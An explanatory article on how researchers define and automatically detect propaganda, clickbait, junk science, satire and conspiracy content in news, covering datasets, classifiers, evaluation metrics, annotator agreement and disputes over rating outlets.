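# Detecting propaganda, clickbait, junk science, satire and conspiracy content in news: definitions, detectability and overlap

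## How software sorts news articles into categories

Automated news classification uses natural language processing, the field of computing that deals with human language, to assign articles to categories based on their text. Many systems sort by subject, such as sport or finance. Other research looks for articles that call for caution, and often uses five categories. Propaganda promotes a political cause. Clickbait exaggerates or twists information to grab attention. Junk science presents untested theories as scientific fact. Satire uses humour or irony to criticise or amuse. A conspiracy theory blames an event on a covert and influential group. Researchers use these categories to flag articles for closer inspection, rate websites, and judge an article's purpose.

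### Falsehood, deception and purpose

*Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (Subbiah, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three questions about a news article: factuality (does the article rely on false information?), authorial deception (did the author knowingly mislead the reader?) and agenda (to what end?). More generally, an agenda is what the author wants readers to believe or do. Misinformation is news that relies on false information, whatever its author believed. Disinformation also involves intent to deceive. Neither term covers the author's purpose, though the harm depends heavily on it. A made-up story about a vaccine death can do more harm than one about a celebrity divorce, even if both are equally false and deliberate.

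The five categories are a poor guide to whether an article is true. Satire is often obviously false, and propaganda can contain a good deal of truth. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) describes propagandist news as a mixture of slanted messages and factual reports. Junk science comes closest to a judgement about truth, but even that label criticises missing evidence. It is also often impossible to tell from a text alone whether it is true. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight experts examined 1,230 short claims from 29 research datasets, and each found at least half impossible to check without searching for outside evidence.

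Deception is even harder to identify because it depends on the author's state of mind. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that can trigger cognitive biases in readers, avoids this problem by having annotators mark the cue in the text without inferring what the author intended.

An article's purpose shows more in its wording, such as loaded terms, an overselling headline or talk of a hidden villain, so Subbiah and colleagues used the categories as clues to agenda. They told their annotators to assume that each article contained some false claims and not to look anything up. Category is still only a loose guide to purpose, because clickbait is often just marketing and people can spread junk science in good faith.

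### From a pile of articles to a classifier

A classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a category, usually with a score for how well the text fits. Subbiah and colleagues followed the usual steps to build one detector per category.

The researchers began by collecting articles, mostly from the FakeNewsCorpus, a large scrape of websites that frequently post misinformation. Much of the scrape did not look like news, so they kept only websites that also appeared in other research datasets. Each website already had one or more category labels, which they applied to its articles. For each detector, they drew 2,500 articles with the relevant label and, when possible, a larger number without it. They gave articles from prolific websites a lower chance of selection so that a few sites would not dominate. They also deleted web addresses and site names from the text, because a program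 could otherwise match the name to the label and ignore everything else.

The next step turns each text into numbers called features. Training then adjusts the program's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs match the labels on the training articles as closely as possible. Researchers keep two sets of articles out of training. They use the validation set during development, for instance to decide when to stop training, and the test set only for the final score. Subbiah and colleagues held back 500 articles for each set. Their test articles came from websites that had supplied no training data, which is called an unseen-source test.

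Testing a classifier on held-out articles guards against simple memorisation but not against quirks in how the data was collected. Thibault and colleagues trained a basic classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, and in twelve datasets those words predicted the truth labels suspiciously well. In one collection of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician was labelled "false". A test set from the same collection has the same quirk, so a program that exploits it will score well.

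### Three ways to classify a text

The simplest classifiers count words. They represent each article by how often each word occurs in it, usually giving less weight to words that appear in most articles (a scheme called TF-IDF). Logistic regression then finds a weight for each word, which is positive if the word makes the category more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. For a new article, the program multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In an invented example, a clickbait detector has a constant of −1.5 and weights of 1.6 for "shocking", 1.1 for "trick" and zero for all other words. A headline with both words has a sum of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. With "shocking" alone, the sum is 0.1 and the probability is 0.52. The weights show which words produced the result, but the method ignores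 word order.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes word order into account. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of text, so its numerical representation of a word depends on the words around it. To fine-tune BERT for sorting articles, researchers add a small output layer and continue the training on labelled articles. The fine-tuned model can in principle detect that "You won't believe what the senator did next" withholds information, even though each word is ordinary.

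Complex models do not always classify articles much more accurately than simple ones. On a collection of English propaganda and mainstream articles, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 99.7% accuracy and a word-count model reached 98.5%. Faye and colleagues, who report both figures, are suspicious of them. The propaganda came from only five sources, and since counting words worked nearly as well as a language model, the task was probably easier than recognising propaganda in general.

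A large language model (LLM) can classify articles without being trained on labelled examples. The user writes an instruction such as "Satire uses humour, irony or exaggeration to criticise or amuse. Is this article satire?" and adds the article. A longer instruction, called a codebook, also gives rules and borderline examples. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) compared such prompting with fine-tuning on ten datasets in five languages and found that fine-tuning usually performed better. On articles labelled for extreme partisanship, Llama 3.1 with a codebook reached an F1 score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.865. The LLMs tested were small, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

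When an LLM sorts articles, its labels depend partly on the definition it is given for each category. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same texts using competing published definitions, and then using paraphrases of a single definition. For all six concepts tested, changing the definition changed more labels than paraphrasing it did. For fake news, Qwen 3.6 changed 14.3% of its labels when the definition changed and 4.9% when only the wording did. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 61%, but this figure is close to meaningless because the texts were single sentences, some of the definitions required facts about the news outlet, and the model ended up giving whole batches of texts a single label.

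### Labels for websites and labels for articles

An article-level label comes from someone who read the article, while a source-level label is given to a whole website and applied to every article on it. Source-level labels are cheaper. Subbiah and colleagues paid students 20 dollars an hour to read articles and ended up with 506 labelled articles, of which only 15 contained junk science, too few to train a junk science detector. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, labelled 4.2 million articles by rating just 488 publishers, using verdicts from the volunteer-run website Media Bias/Fact Check.

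A source-level label used this way is a weak label, meaning an easily obtained but error-prone substitute for the label one wants. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) distinguishes inexact labels, which are too coarse, from inaccurate ones, which are low quality. A website's label is inexact because it covers the whole site, and it is wrong for some of the site's articles.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether labels apply to websites or to individual articles. *Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots* (2021) cites earlier work in which training on website labels and testing on article labels barely reduced accuracy, because the two kinds of label are strongly correlated. But when Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from across their classes of publisher, they judged only 30 likely or certainly not credible. All but four of the 30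 came from publishers with a bad rating, so the ratings carry some information. The low total nevertheless suggests that many articles from badly rated publishers were unobjectionable when read alone.

Article-level labels have weaknesses too, since annotators may recognise the outlet and judge the article by its reputation. For this reason, the annotators for *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News* (2024) did not see the web address. Subbiah and colleagues instead prompted their annotators to look first for the category already assigned to the website. This saved time, but it probably made the article-level labels more similar to the source-level ones.

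Classifiers also differ in how many categories they can assign to an article. Multi-class classification assigns exactly one, while multi-label classification allows several or none. Faye and colleagues use both in one system, which labels each article as reporting, opinion or satire and also marks any number of 23 persuasion techniques in it. A satirical piece with a clickbait headline can receive both labels in a multi-label scheme, but in a multi-class scheme one of the two correct answers will count as an error. Articles that fit more than one category are common, judging by the 506 articles from Subbiah and colleagues, which received 882 labels from a list of eleven.

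### Reading the scores

This table, which researchers call a confusion table, shows invented results for a satire detector tested on 1,000 articles, 50 of them satire.

| | Flagged as satire | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not satire | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all articles that the detector classified correctly, here (30 + 920)/1,000, or 95%. A program that never flagged anything would also classify 950 articles correctly and score 95%, without finding a single piece of satire. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of a detector for a rare category, because the score mostly reflects how rare the category is.

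Precision is the share of flagged articles that are satire, here 30/60, or 50%. Recall is the share of satire that the detector flagged, here 30/50, or 60%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6/(0.5 + 0.6), or 0.55. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector that flags articles indiscriminately scores poorly. Flagging all 1,000 articles would raise recall to 100% but reduce precision to 5%, for an F1 of about 0.10.

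Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class. The detector is right on 60% of the satire and 96.8% of the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 78.4%. The program that never flags anything gets 0% and 100%, which average to 50%, the same as random guessing. Real studies show a smaller gap between accuracy and balanced accuracy. When Subbiah and colleagues sorted articles into harmful and benign agendas, always answering "benign" gave an accuracy of 58.4% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

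F1 has a weakness of its own, in that it depends on the mix of articles. Suppose the same detector, with the same error rates, faced 500 satirical articles and 500 others. Its balanced accuracy would not move, but its F1 would rise from 0.55 to 0.74. Comparing F1 scores across datasets with different mixes is therefore risky. Verhoeven and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones and is less sensitive to the mix. In terms of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN), it is

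(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The invented detector scores 0.52 on the original table and 0.61 on the even mix. On a sample of 28,000 articles with publisher labels, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 0.41 for a fine-tuned model and 0.52 for DeepSeek Reasoner, a far larger LLM that writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning often drew on prior knowledge of the publishers and people quoted, which may explain part of the lead.

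Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, used LLM judgements of websites' articles to sort the websites into five levels of factual reliability. One version of their system had an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro F1 of only 0.71. Intersection over union is the number of articles that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. For the satire table it is 30/80, or 0.375.

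### When annotators disagree

All these measures treat the human label as the truth, although people who read the same article often choose different labels. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of the 1,000 articles as satire but have only 25 in common. They disagree about 50 articles and agree on 95%, which again sounds excellent and again mostly reflects how rare satire is. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

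alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

If two people each mark 5% of articles and disagree on 5% of all articles, their raw agreement is 95%. If they had marked articles at random at the same rate, they would disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of them. Alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, is therefore 1 − 5/9.5, or about 0.47. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found the same pattern of high raw agreement and low alpha when they recoded texts from 14 political science studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45.

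If we treat one annotator's labels as the truth and score the other annotator as a classifier, she gets 50% precision, 50% recall and an F1 of 0.5, slightly worse than the detector in the table. Once a detector agrees with the labels as well as people agree with each other, a higher score may only mean that it has learned one annotator's habits.

Readers agree only moderately, at best, on news categories. Subbiah and colleagues gave 90 extra articles to several students each and measured the consistency of their answers with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha was 0.78 for ratings of how harmful an article's agenda was and 0.53 for the presence of features such as propaganda or clickbait. Random answers gave less than 0.06. The 0.78 and 0.53 are not strictly comparable, because students rated harm on a five-point scale and answered a different set of questions about the features. But if readers do agree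 less about the categories than about the agenda, that is a problem for a method that infers the agenda from the categories.

Some of the disagreement comes from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement (alpha) among their three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some also comes from the texts themselves. On the more reliable tasks, LLMs matched a human coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66% when they disagreed. So when people disagree about an article, an LLM's failure to match the human label is weak evidence that the LLM is wrong.

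Training helps annotators label more consistently. The two annotators for *BAIT* went through two rounds of calibration, and a third person reviewed every label. During calibration, the team also dropped several biases that had no reliable signals in the text. Dropping them made the remaining labels more consistent, but the dataset covers less of what the team set out to study. Nakamura and colleagues describe an extreme case of this trade-off, in which anyone can replicate a keyword count but the count usually misses much of the concept.

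## Where the category lists come from and what they sort by

The website labels in the FakeNewsCorpus, the scrape that supplied most of Subbiah and colleagues' articles, began as a reading aid for an undergraduate class. In November 2016 Melissa Zimdars, an assistant professor of communication and media at Merrimack College in Massachusetts, drew up a list of sites to read with care after noticing students citing websites such as Natural News in their papers. She shared it on Facebook and made it public so that other teachers could use it. The list had about 130 sites at first, according to Nieman Lab's *The fake news wars go viral with Melissa's list* (2016). By that Thursday people had shared it about 25,000 times, Zimdars wrote in *My 'fake news list' went viral* (2016), a Washington Post essay that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted.

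The first version had four groups, which Shenandoah University's library guide *What is Fake News?* still lists: false or regularly misleading sites, possibly unreliable sites, sites with clickbait headlines, and satire. These groups mixed judgements about truth with judgements about headlines and genre, which caused trouble within two days. Upworthy, which collects progressive-leaning stories, was on the list only for its headlines, but it appeared next to sites that invent news. Zimdars removed it and five others while she reconsidered. Some satire sites asked her to add them. She told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer Handbook Fake News Edition* that they did not want readers to mistake them for real news.

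### OpenSources

With help from librarians, Zimdars expanded the list into OpenSources, a public database of website labels. The version in Zimdars's *False, Misleading, Clickbait-y, and/or Satirical "News" Sources* has 1,001 entries, drawn from her original list, other people's lists and readers' suggestions. Each entry has up to three tags. Many entries are still marked "unknown" because nobody has analysed them, and Zimdars no longer updates the list.

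The analysis had six steps. Zimdars and the librarians looked at the web address, because endings like ".com.co" often mark an imitation of a well-known outlet. They looked up the people behind the site and checked whether fact-checkers had written about it or whether it had a disclaimer saying it was satire. They checked the studies and officials cited in the site's articles. They looked for capital letters, words like "SLAUGHTER!" and signs that nobody had edited the text. They considered the design, because many dubious sites have cluttered pages and crudely altered photographs. Finally, they compared the site's social media posts with the articles the posts promoted. Zimdars thought this last step was better at catching misleading sites than fake ones.

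There are 13 tags: fake, satire, extreme bias, conspiracy, rumor, state news, junk science, hate, clickbait, unreliable, political, reliable and unknown. None is for propaganda, and the closest is extreme bias, which covers sites that push a particular point of view and may use propaganda. State news also overlaps with propaganda, but it covers only government-approved outlets in repressive countries. Anyone who wants articles labelled as propaganda has to get the labels elsewhere or use extreme bias as a substitute.

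Zimdars and the librarians did not always apply the tags as she defined them. She defined clickbait sites as those that put exaggerated headlines on generally credible content. Yet worldwidehealthy.com has the tags "junksci" and "clickbait", and notallowedto.com has "clickbait" and "fake". A site that fabricates news can hardly be generally credible, so in practice they seem to have used "clickbait" for any site with exaggerated headlines. A few sites also appear more than once with different tags. One entry for patriotnewsdaily.com has the tag "bias" and another has "satire", so it is unclear whether the site is intended as satire.

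### Millions of articles with inherited labels

In late 2017 and early 2018, the developer of the FakeNewsCorpus scraped 8,529,090 articles from 647 websites and labelled them according to OpenSources. *Fake News Opensources*, a cleaned version without the duplicates, has 5,915,569 articles.

| Label | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1,807,323 | 30.6% |
| Political | 968,205 | 16.4% |
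| Bias | 769,874 | 13.0% |
| Fake | 762,178 | 12.9% |
| Conspiracy | 494,184 | 8.4% |
| Rumor | 375,963 | 6.4% |
| Unknown | 230,532 | 3.9% |
| Clickbait | 174,176 | 2.9% |
| Unreliable | 104,537 | 1.8% |
| Satire | 84,735 | 1.4% |
| Junk science | 79,099 | 1.3% |
| Hate | 64,763 | 1.1% |

Conspiracy, clickbait, satire and junk science together make up 14% of the articles, and well over half of those are conspiracy. The "reliable" class is the largest, but Zimdars left mainstream outlets off her list because most readers already know them. So most of the reliable articles probably come from outlets that never went through her six steps.

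Each article has a single label, even if its website has several tags. The sample record in the documentation comes from The Daily Caller, which Zimdars tagged as political, clickbait and bias, but the record is labeled only "political". The record may not even be an article, since its web address is for the second page of a list of stories, its title is "The Daily Caller", and its seven listed authors include "Admin". According to the documentation, nobody filtered the data by hand, so some labels may be wrong and some addresses may not lead to articles, but this should not matter in practice for machine learning. That is plausible for scattered errors, which may average out over millions of articles, but dropping a website's second and third tags affects every article on the site in the same way.

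Researchers have also used OpenSources to study what people share. Bovet and Makse (2018), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, found 30.7 million tweets that linked to news outlets. About 10% linked to sites with fake news or conspiracy theories, and 15% to extremely biased ones. These figures count links to outlets, so they do not measure how many of the articles were false. Bovet and Makse's "fake news" class also includes conspiracy sites, for which Zimdars had a separate tag. The most-shared site in that class was The Gateway Pundit, which Zimdars's document tags as bias, conspiracy and unreliable, but not fake.

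### Other ways to divide up misleading news

Some schemes have fewer, broader classes. Media Bias/Fact Check puts conspiracy and pseudoscience websites in one class, so a site that promotes miracle cures gets the same label as one about secret world governments. *Social Media, News and Political Information during the US Election* (2018), an Oxford study, has an even broader class, "junk news", which covers propaganda and hyper-partisan or conspiratorial news. It puts political jokes in a separate class for humour and entertainment. Broad classes avoid some disputes about where one category ends and the next begins, but a detector trained on them can't separate conspiracy theories from the other content in their class.

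Academics have tried to identify the properties that distinguish the categories. In *Defining "Fake News"*, Tandoc, Lim and Ling (2018) reviewed 34 academic articles from 2003 to 2017 that used the term "fake news" and found six different meanings. They arranged these by how much the content relies on facts and whether its author intends to deceive.

| | Strong intention to deceive | Weak intention to deceive |
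|---|---|---|
| Largely factual | Native advertising, propaganda, manipulated images | News satire |
| Largely invented | Fabrication | News parody |

Native advertising is advertising in the form of a news story. Satire, as on *The Daily Show*, comments on real events, while parody, as in *The Onion*, makes events up.

The grid works less well for the other categories. A conspiracy theorist who sincerely believes a baseless story is not trying to deceive anyone, so the grid puts the story in the same cell as *The Onion*. A third property, whether the reader understands that the content may be false, would separate them. *Multi-label multi-class COVID-19 Arabic Twitter dataset* includes this property in its list, together with factuality and intent to harm. Tandoc and colleagues also discuss the audience, and suggest that a fabricated story is only fiction until somebody believes it. If so,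 nobody could label an article from its text alone, because its category would depend on whether readers believed it.

Terian, in *What Kind of News*, objects that this typology includes far too much, since satire is partly fiction and advertising is meant to sell things. Tandoc and colleagues don't consider satire fake news either; they were mapping how other scholars had used the term. The objection is a good reason not to call all six types "fake news", but it doesn't undermine the two properties underlying the typology.

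In 2017, the researcher Claire Wardle proposed seven types of misinformation, in rough order of harm. Satire or parody comes first. In a false connection, the headline or picture does not match the story. Misleading content frames an issue or person unfairly, and false context attaches the wrong background to genuine material. Imposter content impersonates a real source, manipulated content alters genuine material, and fabricated content is entirely false. *Does Disinformation Toward Women Politicians Reflect Gender Stereotypes?* uses Wardle's types to code disinformation and counts clickbait headlines as false connections.

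Propaganda is missing from the seven types because Wardle treats it as a motive. A table in *Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024) matches the types with eight possible motives, such as profit, partisanship and propaganda. Propaganda can be a motive for five of the types, all except satire and false connection. The table therefore separates what an item is from why somebody made it, which a flat list of labels does not do.

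### Four families of features

Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2019) wanted distinctions specific enough for machine learning. In *"Fake News" Is Not Simply False Information*, they divide what people call fake news into seven types: false news, polarized content, satire, misreporting, commentary, persuasive information and citizen journalism. They compare these with real news using four families of features.

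Message features describe the article itself, including whether its claims are accurate, what evidence it gives, how well edited it is, how emotional its language is, and whether its headline exaggerates. Source features describe where the information comes from, including who wrote the article, what kind of organisation published it, and whether the people it quotes are real and independent of one another. Structural features are properties of the website, such as an odd web address or an "About us" page that names no editors. Network features describe how the article spreads, including who shares it and whether automated accounts are involved.

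The families are most useful in combination. A satirical story and a fabricated one may both be entirely untrue, so checking their accuracy cannot separate them, but checking the website for a disclaimer can. An honest reporting mistake may read exactly like a deliberate falsehood, so it helps to know whether the publisher has a real newsroom and corrects its errors. Commentary and straight news can draw on the same facts and come from the same newspaper, so wording matters most in telling them apart.

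A program given only an article's text can use message features and whatever the text reveals about its sources. It has no access to the website's design or to how the article spread, and Subbiah and colleagues' detectors were not given the web address either. But Zimdars and the librarians relied on addresses, owners and design when they chose the tags, so the program has to use wording alone to predict labels that people based partly on other evidence.

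Researchers who want to use network features often can't get them. *Fake News Theories* (2026) collects social science theories that predict how fake and real news differ, and groups them by content, source and network. One content theory, the illusory truth effect, is that people are more inclined to believe what they have heard before, which implies that fake news should be more repetitive. The researchers did not test the network theories because the standard datasets don't record how stories spread.

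### One article, four labels

The five categories in Subbiah and colleagues' study describe different properties of an article. Propaganda is defined by its purpose, clickbait by its presentation and junk science by its lack of evidence. Satire is a genre with a particular intent, and a conspiracy theory is a form of explanation. We can't infer the quality of an article's evidence from its purpose, or the style of its headline from either, so one article can fit several categories.

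*The Web of False Information* (2018) sorts false information into eight types, including clickbait and satire, but acknowledges that one item can belong to several. SFCC Library's guide makes the same point about misleading medical news, which may be invented, may misrepresent real data, may put an alarming title on accurate information, or may satirize modern medicine. Some articles do more than one of these.

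Suppose a website publishes an article headlined "Heart surgeons are furious about this kitchen spice". The article claims that a spoonful of turmeric a day clears blocked arteries, and its only evidence is the recovery of one unnamed man. It says no medical journal has reported the discovery because drug companies and health officials secretly agreed to suppress it. It ends by urging readers to vote for a candidate who will abolish the medicines regulator.

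This invented article is clickbait, junk science, a conspiracy theory and propaganda. An editor could change it so that any one of these labels no longer applied but the other three did. With the headline "Turmeric and heart disease", it would no longer be clickbait, but its argument would be just as bad. If it cited a sound clinical trial instead of the anecdote, the claim about turmeric would no longer be junk science, but the claim about a secret agreement would still be a conspiracy theory. Without the secret agreement, it would be an unsupported health claim with a political appeal at the end. Without the political appeal, it would no longer be propaganda and might just be an attempt to sell turmeric.

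The definitions rule out some combinations with satire, but they allow any combination of the other four categories. If a well-known humour website published the same article word for word, it would probably be satire. It would no longer present the turmeric cure as fact, so it would not really be junk science, and it would be mocking a conspiracy theory rather than proposing one. It could still have a clickbait headline, and it could still be propaganda, since ridicule can be used to promote a candidate.

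Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a large scale in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They had the language model Llama 3.3 write a false statement for each of 1,142 questions, then rewrite each statement in eight styles, including clickbait, satire, propaganda and conspiracy. Human reviewers checked 385 of the passages and judged that 76% kept to the original false statement and 79% matched the intended style. The model could usually change the style without changing the false claim, but it failed often enough to suggest that the two are not completely separable.

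Becker and colleagues then gave the passages to language models as background information for answering the questions. A relevant false passage reduced accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task, but its style made little difference. No style raised or lowered the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with the plain false statement. Human readers may well react differently to a joke or a sensational headline than these models do.

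If an article can belong to several categories, giving it only one label creates false negative examples. Natural News, for example, has the tags "junksci" and "conspiracy". If a dataset keeps only "junksci", every article on the site becomes a negative example of a conspiracy theory, including articles about secret plots. A conspiracy detector trained on this data learns to ignore some of the features that identify conspiracy theories. Using all of a website's tags avoids this error but creates false positive examples, since an ordinary recipe on Natural News would count as both junk science and a conspiracy theory.

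Asking annotators to give each article a single label for its most prominent category would still leave them to decide whether the turmeric article's evidence matters more than its purpose, and the definitions don't help with that. A health researcher and a political scientist might reasonably label it differently, even if they agreed about every sentence.

### Disputes over rating outlets

Outlets and their defenders objected to Zimdars's list almost at once. Shackford (2016), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, asked how Breitbart and RedState had got onto it and worried that a broader definition of fake news would lead to censorship. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative website also on the list, responded with an article, *Fake Professor Calls Free Beacon 'Fake News'*, which presented Zimdars as a left-wing activist.

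Zimdars replied in her essay that her list was never just a "fake news list", since most of the sites on it did not publish intentionally false stories. She said she did not object to political bias as such and wanted students to read these sites alongside others. Some people complained angrily to her that the list included MSNBC but not Fox News, but the entry was for MSNBC.com.co, an imitation.

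The tags in her document partly support her. The Free Beacon has "bias", RedState has "political" and "clickbait", Breitbart has "political", "unreliable" and "bias", and none of the three has "fake". Still, a single list with "False" as the first word of its title was bound to mislead readers. Later users have also blurred her distinctions by merging tags, as Bovet and Makse did.

A more basic objection is that any such rating is an opinion. Zimdars included a disclaimer saying so. Bovet and Makse also concede that classifying outlets is a matter of judgement and open to controversy, but their results did not change significantly when they removed Breitbart, the largest outlet in its class. This is reassuring for a study of overall patterns, but less so for a classifier. If a disputed outlet supplies many of the training articles for a category, the classifier may learn to treat that outlet's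 style as a sign of the category.

Ratings also go out of date. When Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) collected ratings of 194 news outlets for *NELA-GT-2018*, nobody had updated the OpenSources files for two years, and many of the websites they listed no longer existed. Websites can also change owners or editorial policy, so even a correct rating may not fit articles published later.

Nørregaard and colleagues combined eight raters to reduce their dependence on any one. This helps with gaps in coverage, though 40 of the 194 outlets still had no rating. It is less clear that combining raters helps with disagreements, because the eight measure different things. The Pew Research Center asked liberals and conservatives which outlets they trust, AllSides rates political leaning, and PolitiFact checks individual statements. An outlet could have a strong political leaning, the trust of half the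 country and a good record on facts, so these three ratings could differ and all be correct.

Some raters try to answer the charge that their ratings are arbitrary by publishing their procedures. Media Bias/Fact Check scores each outlet on its wording, sourcing, choice of stories and political affiliation, and averages the results. In January 2019, however, Nørregaard and colleagues could not find the individual scores, only the resulting verdicts. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news websites, judged each site on nine yes-or-no criteria worth a total of 100 points and let outlets comment before it published the result. Outsiders can check each of the nine answers, which is harder to do with a tag like "unreliable". Choosing the criteria and their point values still takes judgement.

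Unlike OpenSources, both organisations are still rating outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check has also become a source of training labels, as in Verhoeven and colleagues' study. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against NewsGuard after the conservative broadcaster Newsmax objected to its rating, and in February 2026 NewsGuard was suing the agency, according to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026). Techdirt, which sides firmly with the company, argues that the First Amendment protects ratings because they are opinions, which is also what critics hold against them. By autumn 2026 the case had reached a federal appeals court, where judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about how the FTC's investigation and a merger settlement in the advertising industry had harmed the company (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

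## Propaganda: identifying a purpose from persuasion techniques

The published definitions of propaganda all describe it as an attempt to influence people, but they differ on whether the attempt must be deliberate, organised, manipulative or political. Researchers who want to detect propaganda have to choose a definition, and their choice determines how much ordinary journalism counts as propaganda.

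### Five definitions and four test cases

In 1938 the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American research group, defined propaganda as opinion or action deliberately designed to influence others "with reference to predetermined ends". *Proppy* (Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues, 2019) adopts this definition for its propaganda detector. It also cites the French sociologist Jacques Ellul's much broader view that any biased message is propaganda, even if its author is unaware of the bias.

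Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, who wrote a standard textbook, define propaganda more strictly. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) quotes their definition, which begins "the deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior". The philosopher Jason Stanley, in *How Propaganda Works* (2015), focuses more on how a message uses political ideals. The message may promote an ideal by emotional or other non-rational means, or appeal to an ideal while undermining it, like a speech that invokes freedom to justify censorship. Subbiah and colleagues gave their student annotators the simplest definition, "promoting or publicizing a particular political cause or perspective".

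The table applies each definition to a candidate's campaign leaflet, a signed editorial, a news report that is true but leaves out one side, and a health agency's emotional appeal for vaccination.

| Definition | Leaflet | Editorial | One-sided report | Health appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Propaganda Analysis | Yes | Yes | If the slant is deliberate | Yes |
| Ellul | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it is biased |
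| Jowett and O'Donnell | If it manipulates | Rarely, if it stands alone | If it is part of a campaign | If it manipulates |
| Stanley | If it relies on emotion or betrays an ideal | Not if it argues honestly | If it poses as balanced | Yes |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Yes | If it is political | If it favours a political side | If the cause is political |

The Institute's definition excludes unconscious bias but includes editorials, since their writers mean to persuade. Ellul's view and Subbiah and colleagues' definition don't separate propaganda from either bias or opinion. Jowett and O'Donnell's definition separates them best, because a single editorial is hardly systematic. But applying it requires knowing what else the publisher has put out and why, which a single article rarely reveals. Stanley's account allows for reasoned opinion that isn't propaganda, though people with different politics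 will disagree about which messages betray an ideal.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, define media bias as reporting that supports an existing narrative, consciously or not, and propaganda as doing so on purpose. They accept that successful polio vaccination campaigns, which often relied on emotional appeals, therefore count as propaganda, however good the cause. They also concede that the techniques are the same whether or not the bias is intentional.

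### Scoring whole articles

Proppy gives each article a propaganda score. To train it, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues built QProp, a collection of 51,294 articles from 104 outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check had listed ten of these outlets as sources of propaganda, so all 5,737 of their articles were labelled as propaganda. The 45,557 articles from the other 94 outlets, which ranged politically from left to right, were labelled as non-propaganda. An earlier collection had only two propaganda sites, one of which was Natural News, and did not record each article's source.

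The classifier is a form of logistic regression, and the experiments compared several kinds of features. The baseline used sequences of one to three words. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues suspected that these mostly reveal an article's topic and outlet, and that writing style would work better on unfamiliar outlets. They tried counts of words from 18 lists, such as swear words and hedges like "perhaps". They measured vocabulary richness, for instance by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. They also used readability formulas, such as the Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

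0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

An article with 20 words per sentence and 10% long words has an index of 12. Another set of features, NELA, combines 130 measurements of properties such as emotion, complexity and moral language. Sequences of three characters, which capture prefixes, word endings and punctuation, were the crudest features and also the most successful.

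Word sequences reached an F1 of 0.76 and character sequences 0.82 when the test articles came from the same outlets as the training articles. On unseen outlets, they scored 0.45 and 0.64, and the best combination of features, which left out word sequences, scored 0.66. All of these results are well above the score of about 0.20 that flagging every article would get in either test, but readability alone scored only 0.22 on familiar outlets. Style clearly carried over to new outlets better than vocabulary did, although the two tests are not perfectly comparable because the second had fewer propaganda articles to train on.

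Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues' website sorted articles into five bands by propaganda score, because they did not want to call a whole article propaganda when perhaps only parts of it were. For the July 2018 meeting between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, it gave two news articles scores of 0.28 and 0.32, and an opinion column about the aftermath 0.95. The column's high score may be right, but a program that had only learned to recognise opinion writing would have ranked the three articles in much the same way.

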